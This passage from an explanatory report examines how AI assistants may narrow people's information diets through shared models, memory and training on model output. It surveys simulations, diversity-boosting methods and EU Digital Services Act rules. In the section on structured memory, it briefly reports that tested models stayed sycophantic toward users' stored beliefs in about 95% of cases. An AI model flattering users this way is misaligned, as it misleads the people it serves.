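These systems sorted people and texts into categories, so the results don't apply directly to assistants that write answers. Overlap between the answers of different companies' assistants doesn't show that they make the same mistakes either, because two assistants also agree when both are right. To know how much a second assistant's opinion is worth, researchers would have to count how often assistants are wrong about the same thing.

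### Giving up on a good idea too early

Averages help with questions that people already know to ask. A society also has to make new discoveries, which requires somebody to try approaches that most people think are unlikely to work. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) and *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010).

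In Zollman's models, scientists choose between an established method and a new one that is slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better, sees the results of some colleagues, and updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. If everyone sees everyone's results, an unlucky run of early trials can persuade the whole community to drop the better method, and nobody then produces the results that would correct the mistake. Communities whose members see fewer colleagues' results take longer to agree, but are more likely to agree on the better method.

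Suppose an old treatment cures half of all patients and a new one cures 60%, and doctors abandon the new one if it cures fewer than half the patients in a first trial. If all the doctors pool the results from 40 patients, they have about a 7% chance of abandoning the better treatment. If four separate groups each judge by their own ten patients, any one group has a 17% chance of abandoning it, but the chance that all four do is less than 0.1%. The separate groups make more mistakes, and some patients get the worse treatment for longer. But at least one group almost always keeps using the better treatment until the others hear about it.

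Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, most researchers abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, and it stayed neglected until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s. An assistant that gives every doctor the same summary of the same early results would have the same effect as adding links between the doctors.

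Researchers disagree about how often this matters. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that fewer links help only when the problem is hard, as it is when the methods are nearly equal, the community is small or each scientist collects little data. On easier problems, well-connected communities are about as reliable and reach agreement faster. Zollman also found that scientists with strong initial opinions can keep an idea alive even when everyone sees all the results. A few doctors who distrust the assistant might therefore be enough to protect a neglected idea. But if scientists are both stubborn and poorly connected, they may not agree for a very long time.

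Lu Hong and Scott Page made a related argument about problem-solving in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Their simulated solvers look for the highest value on a ring of numbers. Each has its own short list of step sizes and moves whenever one of those steps leads to a higher number. In a group, when one solver gets stuck, the next continues from the same spot. Groups picked at random often beat groups of the best individuals, because the best individuals tended to use similar steps and got stuck in the same places.

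Suppose a strong solver gets stuck at 20 spots out of 100 and a weaker one at 30. Three strong solvers who think alike still get stuck at the same 20, while three weaker solvers who get stuck independently of one another would all be stuck at only about three (0.3³ × 100 = 2.7). Residents who use copies of one assistant to look for a better tram route are in a similar position to the three strong solvers, except for whatever ideas of their own they add.

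The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem Hong and Page published alongside the simulation follows almost trivially from its assumptions and has little bearing on real groups. Grim, Singer and colleagues showed in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) that the simulation's result depends on the numbers being scattered at random around the ring. On a random ring, a solver's success on one problem does little to predict success on the next. When the researchers made neighboring values more alike, skill carried over to new problems, and groups of the best solvers could win. The model also assumes that everyone recognizes a better solution when they see one. That may be nearly true of engineers comparing construction costs, but a shopkeeper and a cyclist may disagree about which tram route is better.

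### When the source learns from its readers

Assistants also change over time, partly because they are trained on what people write after using them. Peterson (2024) argues in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* that this could lead to knowledge collapse, a progressive shrinking of the range of knowledge that people can readily reach or still use.

Peterson models knowledge as a roughly bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. People can pay full price to learn from the whole curve, or less for AI-assisted learning that returns only material from near the center. What they learn becomes public, and public beliefs are estimated from the 100 most recent contributions. In the model, when the AI option is 20% cheaper, public beliefs end up 2.3 times further from the truth than with no discount.

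People in this model can still use other sources if they think rare knowledge is worth the extra effort, which limits the damage without removing it. The model may also be too pessimistic in assuming that AI returns only the most common knowledge. Wright and colleagues regard the growing range of claims in AI models' answers as evidence against the predicted collapse, although web search still offers a wider range.

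What a society loses by relying on the same models depends a lot on what people do when an answer fails. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes Collins and colleagues' simulation of Rogers' paradox, in which easy copying may leave a population no better off on average because, as more people copy, fewer find out what has changed in the world. Adding an AI system that tracked the population's average belief didn't remove the paradox, but letting people learn for themselves after copying failed did. People have to notice that an answer has failed before they look elsewhere, though, and they may never notice if it merely leaves something out.

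Public writing can narrow even if nobody trains a new model, because assistants also retrieve pages from the web. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for candidates for an article on the best movie of all time, then writes the article themselves. AI-text detectors would not flag the article, but the movies still came from the model. If the assistant later retrieves the article, its own list will appear to have been confirmed by a human. Writers who rely on Google's top results can cause the same problem, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

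The danger in this loop is that people count the same evidence twice. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a group of people who each collect their own evidence about some quantity and share their beliefs with an AI system. The system pools the beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already contains what they told the system. They become more confident, the system absorbs the extra confidence, and the next report is more confident still. For N − 1 people and one AI system, the group locks in a false belief if

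(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight the system gives to each person's belief and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the system's. Below the threshold, everyone eventually learns the truth from their own evidence.

With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. But the weights may shrink as the group grows. If the system averages its users' beliefs, each person has a weight of 1/100, the left side of the condition reduces to λ₂, and lock-in requires people to trust the system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less weight to each voice in a large group. They also argue that tailoring a model to each user doesn't solve the problem, because it replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, each of which locks in when λ₁λ₂ > 1.

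The empirical evidence is mixed. In a simulation, 100 copies of a small language model played people who repeatedly consulted an authority about four debates taken from Reddit. In every debate, opinions ended up close together near one extreme. But because one model played all the people, their opinions may have converged more easily than real people's would.

The researchers also studied 837,989 real conversations from a site that gave people free access to ChatGPT models for a year. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' own messages were. That variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. This fits the hypothesis that models trained on more recent human data reinforce what people already say. When the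 researchers followed the most active 1% of users, all six estimates pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the findings early-stage evidence and say they don't know what caused the drops.

### One large source or several local ones

Newspapers and textbooks also repeat what the public already believes, and societies have survived them. A possible reason is that there have been many of them, each serving a particular place or subject. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model the difference. People start with independent pieces of evidence and then repeatedly average their own group's beliefs with those of others. An AI system is added to the network through two rules:

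new belief = (1 − β) × average of the beliefs a person hears + β × AI output

new AI output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of everyone's beliefs

Here β is how much a person relies on the AI system, and a low ρ means the system updates quickly. The researchers compare the belief everyone finally reaches with the plain average of all the original evidence.

Social learning is distorted even without AI. Suppose two thirds of a city's residents live in the suburbs and one third in the center, and that people are five times as likely to be connected to someone in their own area as to someone in the other area. By the model's equations, the suburbs get 76% of the influence on the final belief, rather than the 67% that matches their share of the population, because their residents mostly hear each other. If the two areas hardly communicated, the figure would approach 80%. In the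 model, an AI system that gives the suburbs more than 80% of the weight in its training data always makes the distortion worse.

Giving the smaller group extra weight doesn't reliably fix the problem, since it can overcorrect. If the system updates below a certain speed, some range of training weights improves the final belief for every pattern of AI use and every degree of separation that the researchers consider. Above that speed, practically no choice of weights does this for all of them, because the system keeps learning from beliefs it has just influenced. Improving beliefs in every case is a demanding standard, and a fast system can fail it and still help in a particular city.

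In the model, local sources improve beliefs on every subject, compared with having no sources at all, if each source learns only from people with first-hand knowledge of its subject and those people rely on it more than others do. Replacing the local sources with a single global one makes beliefs about at least one subject worse. Acemoglu and colleagues give local newspapers as an example, but the result would not apply to a newspaper that mostly repeats the mayor's office, because the model assumes that each local source learns from people with first-hand knowledge.

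### When people stop finding things out

All of these loops depend on people continuing to collect evidence, and good advice may discourage them from doing so. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a model in which a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of one's own case, such as a patient's symptoms. In the model, people who study their own case also add a little to general knowledge, as when a programmer fixes a bug and posts the solution online. They get almost none of the benefit of that contribution, so they don't take it into account. When an AI agent gives them accurate personal advice, they have less reason to study and so contribute less to general knowledge.

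General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If X is the precision of the public's general knowledge (1 divided by the variance of its error), then

1 / next X = 1 / (X + new contributions) + drift

Suppose the drift is 0.1 and people contribute 5 units in each period. Knowledge then stays at 5. If AI advice permanently halves contributions, knowledge gradually falls 22%, to 3.9, but doesn't collapse. It collapses only if the loss makes people contribute even less. Personal knowledge is worth less when general knowledge is poor, so people study less, and general knowledge falls again.

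Whether that spiral can reach zero depends on the cost of effort, which in the model is e^α / α for effort *e*. Collapse can be a stable outcome only if α is below 1.25. Near collapse, effort is proportional to its marginal benefit raised to the power 1/(α − 1), which is 4 when α = 1.25. For collapse to be stable, then, people would have to cut their studying by more than fifteen sixteenths if the benefit of an extra hour fell by half. Some people might react that strongly in some fields, but that is a strong assumption about people in general. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reviews the model and also concludes that catastrophe is not guaranteed. With a higher α, more accurate AI advice still lowers the stock of knowledge but doesn't destroy it.

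When α is low enough, more accurate advice makes a collapse more likely and, beyond some level of accuracy, certain. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, describes a policy that follows from the model, with a temporary moratorium on AI agents while knowledge recovers and then a permanent cap on their accuracy. But better pooling of human knowledge always helps in the model, because each person's effort then reaches more people.

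The basic model assumes that AI creates no general knowledge, although Acemoglu and colleagues mention in their introduction that AI has helped scientists design new proteins. In an extension where AI generates new knowledge but can't perfectly replace human effort, the worst outcome is a low level of knowledge instead of none. Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model appears and disappears all at once. Real societies have older people who can teach the young what they know, even when the young have little reason to find out for themselves.

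Acemoglu et al. and Kallel both cite real-world evidence from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. According to Kallel, public contributions there fell by 25% as people turned to AI for help. The drop shows that AI can replace public contributions, but not how much knowledge the public lost. If most of the missing questions were repeats of earlier ones, the loss was small.

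### Models trained on model output

If people wrote less, developers would also have less human text for training. Model collapse is the decline in a model's quality when developers train it on text that earlier models produced. In each round of training, more rare material can drop out of the data, and a model can't recover it from its own output.

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models would withstand knowledge collapse better than one. They divided a fixed set of about 0.8 million tokens of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After training, each copy wrote new text. The researchers mixed all the output, divided it equally among the copies, and trained them on it. They continued for ten rounds and measured how well the models could predict real Wikipedia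 text they had not seen.

A single model with all the data did best at first, but it got worse quickly. It had the best average only over fewer than four rounds in one family of models and fewer than three in the other. Over all ten rounds, a group of four models had the best average in both families. The group of 16 started badly because each model had so little data to learn from, but it improved over time. When Hodel and West used a larger model, the single model collapsed faster, and the group of 16 did best over ten rounds.

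Hodel and West suggest that text written by one model contains little that is new to that model but may contain more that is new to another. A second explanation is that each model in a large group trains on less text per round, and therefore on less bad text. The researchers accept that this contributes, but their further tests indicate that the amount of data can't explain the whole difference.

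The models had around 125 to 350 million parameters, far fewer than today's assistants have, and predicting Wikipedia text differs from giving people a wide range of facts. The benefit also came from models trained on different texts, so rival assistants trained on much of the same web might offset fewer of each other's errors.

In the main experiment, model output replaced all the human text after the first round, but developers can keep using human text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that researchers use eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict, and that several of the best-known disaster scenarios depend on unrealistic conditions and are easy to avoid.

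Fresh human text makes a large difference even in small amounts. Suppose that each round of training loses 1% of the variety in the text. After 100 rounds, 37% of the original variety would be left. Now suppose that a tenth of the text in each round is new human writing with all of the original variety. If *v* is the share of variety that remains, then

next v = 0.99 × (0.9v + 0.1)

and *v* settles at about 91% instead of falling toward zero. When Hodel and West replaced a tenth of the model output with real Wikipedia text in every round, the models did better and the single model gained the most, but over ten rounds a group of several models still came out ahead.

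The arithmetic assumes that the new human writing is independent of the models. If someone writes every word of an article about the best movies but takes the list from ChatGPT, the article adds much less variety than a count of human-written words would suggest.

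## Ways to widen answers, and how well they work

The simplest way to stop an assistant's memory from narrowing its answers is to switch memory off, which users can do themselves. All six models that Tan and colleagues tested in MemBubble gave more varied answers without memory. But without it, the shopkeeper on the tram route has to mention the shop whenever it matters. Switching memory off can also give different people more similar answers, as in the earlier case where all four residents hear only about the cost.

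### Sorting memories by subject

Developers could instead keep memory but make it less likely to affect unrelated answers. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, had a language model sort each user's notes under headings such as health, finance and employment. The assistant then received the same notes grouped by subject instead of in one long list. If the shopkeeper asks for a birthday poem, the note about the shop appears under "employment", which may make the model less likely to write about retail.

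The researchers tried this on seven models with PersistBench, a set of 500 tests. In 200 of them, notes about one part of a person's life could wrongly influence an answer about another, which the researchers call leakage. Another 100 tested whether the model used a note when it was useful. The other 200 tested whether stored beliefs made the model sycophantic.

| Notes the model receives | Leakage | Failure to use a helpful note |
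|---|---|---|
| All, in one list | 56% | 23% |
| All, under eleven fixed headings | about 50% | 24% |
| All, under headings that the sorting model can add to | about 47% | 21% |
| Only those that closely resemble the question | 24% | 71% |

Flexible headings reduced leakage in every model, by 8.8 percentage points on average. (The paper gives this as "8.8%", but its figures for individual models fit only a drop in percentage points.) Leakage still occurred in almost half the tests. Leaving out notes that didn't closely resemble the question reduced leakage much more, but the models then failed to use most of the helpful notes. None of the headings reduced sycophancy much, and it stayed at around 95%.

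Sorting takes only one extra call to a language model and no retraining. But the test gave models at most 16 notes per question on average, far fewer than a regular user might build up over several years. Hannoon and colleagues also found that sorting works less well for notes that belong to more than one subject, such as a note about a shop on a tram route.

Sorting probably wouldn't prevent most of the narrowing in MemBubble either, because that benchmark pairs each question with a preference on the same subject. For example, a note that someone admires the guitarist Pat Metheny and a request to name a musician both belong under music. Headings can keep Metheny out of an answer about taxes, but they don't make the model more likely to name other musicians.

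### Changes that users can make

Tan and colleagues tested whether simple changes could restore the lost variety:

- **Rewording the question.** A language model wrote ten versions of each question, and the assistant answered each one once. This made answers more varied both with and without memory.
- **Asking for variety.** An instruction to give diverse answers had little effect alone and added slightly to the effect of rewording.
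- **Raising the temperature.** Making word choice more random than in the main experiment, by going above a temperature of 1.0, added little.
- **More reasoning.** Answers tended to become slightly less varied as GPT-6 Sol reasoned for longer.

None of these methods closed the gap in variety. Even with rewording and an instruction to be diverse, answers were less varied with every memory system than without memory. Rewording also has limited practical use, because a user would have to read ten answers to benefit from it.

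The researchers also varied how many stored items each system retrieved, a setting the developer normally chooses. When the simplest system retrieved one past conversation, memory reduced the number of different answers out of ten by 1.27. When it retrieved twenty, the reduction was 0.88. For mem0, which stores short facts, the reduction was about the same with one item (1.13) as with twenty (1.16).

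### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which means prompting a model for several answers and an estimate of how likely each one is. In their example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee gave the same joke every time. When the prompt asked for five jokes with their probabilities, the model gave five different ones.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by arguing that the most typical reply depends on the request. A model trained to prefer typical answers will respond to a request for one joke with the most typical joke. But if it is asked for a set of jokes with a probability for each, the most typical reply is a varied set, similar to the range of jokes in the text the base model learned from.

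In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests, and people's ratings rose by 25.7%. It recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Anyone using an ordinary assistant can also ask for less common answers, for example by requesting only those with a probability below 10%.

Asking for probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers a model could give. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers after the plain request and 87% with verbalized sampling. A small Llama model covered 92% and 94%, respectively. A resident could therefore probably do about as well by asking, "What are all the main considerations about the tram?"

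Longer lists can also make each answer worse. Zhang and colleagues found that quality fell when they asked for too many answers at once. In *Gacha Decoding* (2026), models that used verbalized sampling wrote single-sentence snippets instead of full stories unless the prompt specified a length. A resident who gets five one-line considerations may learn that air quality matters but not why.

Whether a list widens one person's information diet depends on how much of it the assistant shows them. Suppose the model lists cost, travel times and air quality. If the assistant shows every resident all three, within-user entropy is 1.58 bits and between-user entropy is zero. If it picks one item at random for each resident, pooled entropy across a large city is still 1.58 bits, but all of it comes from differences between residents, because each hears about only one item.

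### New wording or new ideas?

Small changes to a prompt can make answers look much more varied without clearly adding ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics, using a plain request and five alternatives chosen in advance. One alternative asked the model to avoid clichés, and another asked it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else.

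The most effective prompt told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated the number of independent ways the answers' embeddings differed. The poet prompt raised this number from 17.4 to 28.9 for answers from the same model, and from 43.7 to 120.2 for all the models' answers together. Length can't explain the increase, since this prompt produced the shortest answers.

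Schaeffer and colleagues then had a language model label the main idea of each answer. Among the answers it could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the most effective prompts. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of answers the model couldn't classify also rose, from 20% to around 40%. Some of these may contain unusual ideas, and others may just be obscure. The researchers did not measure the quality of the new metaphors.

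Users don't have to write these prompts themselves, because companies can add such instructions behind the scenes. For questions about a tram, though, an unexpected consideration is much more useful than unusual wording.

### Why min-p sampling did little

*Artificial Hivemind* had tried to make answers more varied by changing how a model picks its words. It used min-p sampling, which discards every word or word fragment whose probability is too low compared with the most likely one. A word *w* stays in the running only if

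p(w) ≥ m × p(most likely word)

where *m* is a fraction that the developer chooses, such as 0.1. Suppose a model is about to complete "time is a" and gives "river" a probability of 85%, "thief" 10%, "weaver" 3% and "sculptor" 2%. With *m* at 0.1, the cutoff is 8.5%, so the method discards "weaver" and "sculptor". The chance of "river" rises to 89%, and entropy falls from 0.80 bits to 0.49.

Min-p only removes candidate words, so it can't add variety by itself. It lets developers raise the temperature, which can add variety, without letting in so many ill-fitting words that the text becomes nonsense.

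Human ratings don't show that the combination works either. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed two evaluations run by the team that invented min-p. The first had left out a third of the team's scores. With all the scores included, neither evaluation showed that min-p did better than simpler methods on quality, diversity or the balance between them. Min-p's failure to make answers more varied in *Artificial Hivemind* is therefore weak evidence that only new training can help.

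### Rewarding different answers in training

Training can widen answers without any effort from users, but only developers can do it. One approach, called DARLING, has a model write a group of answers to the same prompt and then rewards answers that are both good and unlike the others. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, give the reward as

reward = quality × (G − size of the answer's set) / (G − 1)

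Here G is the number of answers in the group, and each set contains the answers that mean the same thing. Suppose a model writes eight answers about the tram. Five lead with cost, two with travel times and one with air quality. If all eight have a quality of 0.9, the answers about cost score 0.39 each, those about travel times 0.77, and the one about air quality 0.90. Training then makes the rarer answers more common.

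The formula can also reward a poor answer for being unusual. If the answer about air quality had a quality of only 0.4, it would still score 0.40, slightly more than a much better answer about cost.

Albalak and colleagues point to a further problem they call the creative paradox. Rewarding an unusual answer makes the model more likely to repeat it, so the answer soon stops being unusual. They therefore left the answering model unchanged and trained a second model to write a short hint for each prompt. They rewarded this second model when its hints led to answers that were good, varied and unlike the usual ones.

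In a test with 64 answers per prompt, hints led to an average of 22.8 answers that were good, distinct and unlike the model's usual ones. Two methods that trained the answering model directly, DARLING and a similar one, averaged 16.4 and 7.6. The researchers had trained the hint-writing model with a small open model, but its hints also worked on four commercial ones. With these hints, the commercial models gave 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers, with slightly higher quality scores. Any company that builds an app on someone else's model could use this method, but it would have to run a second model.

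Developers who have a model's parameters can also undo part of its post-training. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes replacing some of the assistant's layers with the base model's. In three families of models, this gave more varied answers to open-ended questions while most of the answers remained correct. Combining it with verbalized sampling gave more varied answers than verbalized sampling alone.

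### Three aims for a pluralistic assistant

These methods reward any difference between good answers. Work on pluralistic alignment asks which differences an assistant should represent. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three possible aims:

- **Overton pluralism:** the assistant presents all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.
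- **Steerable pluralism:** the assistant faithfully answers from a particular perspective on request. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as an example, since it steers a model toward one user's values.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the assistant gives each answer as often as people in some population would.

These methods have different effects on information diets. Suppose a city's residents fall into four equal groups, whose main concerns are shops, travel times, clean air and the budget. The table gives entropy in bits.

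| Kind of assistant | What each resident hears about | Within | Between | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | All four concerns | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Steerable, set to the resident's own view | Their own concern | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Distributional, one answer each | One concern, picked at random | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Distributional, many answers each | All four concerns over time | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Pooled diversity is the same in every row, but only the Overton assistant shows a resident all four concerns in a single answer. If 70% of residents cared most about the budget and 10% about each of the other concerns, the Overton assistant would still have a pooled entropy of 2 bits. The other assistants would drop to 1.36 bits because most of their answers would be about the budget.

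Each aim also requires someone to make a contested choice. An Overton assistant needs a list of reasonable answers, and a steerable one needs limits on which views it will adopt. If the steerable assistant defines those views too broadly, it may stereotype the people who hold them. A distributional assistant needs a population to match, and Sorensen and colleagues ask whose opinions a product used worldwide should reflect. The review *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests combining aims by presenting the range of reasonable views within a particular group. For the shopkeeper, that might mean hearing how different shop owners see the tram.

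Overton pluralism is the closest to what assistants already do, since a long answer often mentions several views. Developers can also train for it. An earlier system used several models, each representing a community, and another model that summarized their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present the range of views.

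### When more variety makes an answer worse

Variety helps only when a question has more than one good answer. If a resident asks when the tram opens, four different dates are worse than one correct date. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers, which people can verify or overwhelmingly agree on, from reasonable ones, which are backed by inconclusive evidence or substantial public support. An Overton assistant should give a range of answers only when there is no single correct one.

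Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling did not reduce factual accuracy or safety in their tests, but this doesn't show that the less likely answers on a list are as reliable as the first. Some of the variety that models lose in post-training consists of mistakes, and a method that restores variety could restore those mistakes too.

False balance is harder to avoid, because measures of diversity such as entropy can reward it. Suppose 95% of engineers think a bridge is safe and 5% don't. An answer that gives each side space in proportion to its support has an entropy of 0.29 bits. An answer that gives them equal space has the maximum entropy, 1 bit, but misleads readers about what engineers think. Training an assistant to maximize entropy would teach it to mislead readers in this way.

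Sorensen and colleagues suggest that an assistant could state how much support or certainty each answer has. The reader would then learn about the 5% without thinking the engineers are evenly divided. But they note that the models of 2024 struggled to express certainty accurately. The remedy also doesn't work for values, because the share of residents who care most about clean air doesn't measure how much clean air matters.

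Wider answers can also be less relevant. An assistant that tells the parent of a child with asthma about every aspect of the tram widens the parent's information diet, but may make the information about air quality harder to find. Counting only the useful options in an answer, as the PRISK test does, is a better guide than counting all of them.

### Several assistants, or a setting for disagreement

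People can also widen their information diets by asking more than one assistant. This needs no new technology, but it takes more time and may require a second subscription. Using more assistants helps less than one might expect, because different companies' models often make the same points and cite many of the same news outlets. A company could switch between models for its users with a router, a program that chooses a model for each question. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* proposes training a router to choose the model likely to give the most varied answers.

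Another option is a setting that controls how much an assistant challenges its user. Joshi (2024), in *For Personalized AI, How Agreeable Is Too Agreeable?*, argues that companies should offer such controls but have little commercial reason to show users views they dislike. She doubts that governments can require diverse answers directly. Such a rule could infringe freedom of speech, and checking compliance would mean reading intimate conversations. Users also shape those conversations, so a one-sided exchange isn't always the assistant's fault.

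A setting helps only the people who turn it on, and those with the narrowest information diets may be the least likely to. Even for people who turn it on, an assistant that disagrees may change few opinions, as in the experiment by Sharma, Liao and Xiao.

### What European law requires

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines that use recommender systems to offer at least one version of each system that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to assess things such as someone's interests or behavior. The article, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, does not mention chatbots.

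ChatGPT joined this group on August 31, 2026, when the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is the first generative AI service to face these rules (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*).

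The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) put its users in the EU at 159.1 million, well above the threshold of 45 million a month. Many ChatGPT conversations involve no search, and the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI may also have to assess the risks of ordinary chat, as a system related to search, but the Commission has not settled this.

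It is also unclear what Article 38 requires of a chatbot. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* notes that regulators must first decide when a chatbot contains a recommender system. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, argues that using memory from past conversations to shape answers should count as profiling. If so, OpenAI might already comply, because it lets people turn off memory and use temporary chats. But she points out that even with memory off, the assistant will use what a user reveals within one conversation, such as a job, an illness and a political leaning.

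How a company presents the option also matters. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities (EDPB, 2025), platforms should show the versions with and without profiling equally and not nudge people toward profiling. They should also stop collecting data to profile a user while the version without profiling is on. If regulators applied this to ChatGPT, it could not keep adding to a user's profile while memory was off.

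Even if read strictly, Article 38 would address only one of the two worries about information diets. It would let people opt out of answers narrowed by the assistant's memory of them, but the alternative is an assistant that treats everyone alike, and the article doesn't require that assistant's answers to be varied.

Other parts of the law could do more about shared models. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI will have to assess risks to media pluralism, and this could include assessing how ChatGPT chooses its sources. Approved researchers will also be able to request data on such risks. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by reducing visits to news sites. With similar access to ChatGPT's data, researchers could compare the sources real users see with memory on and off.
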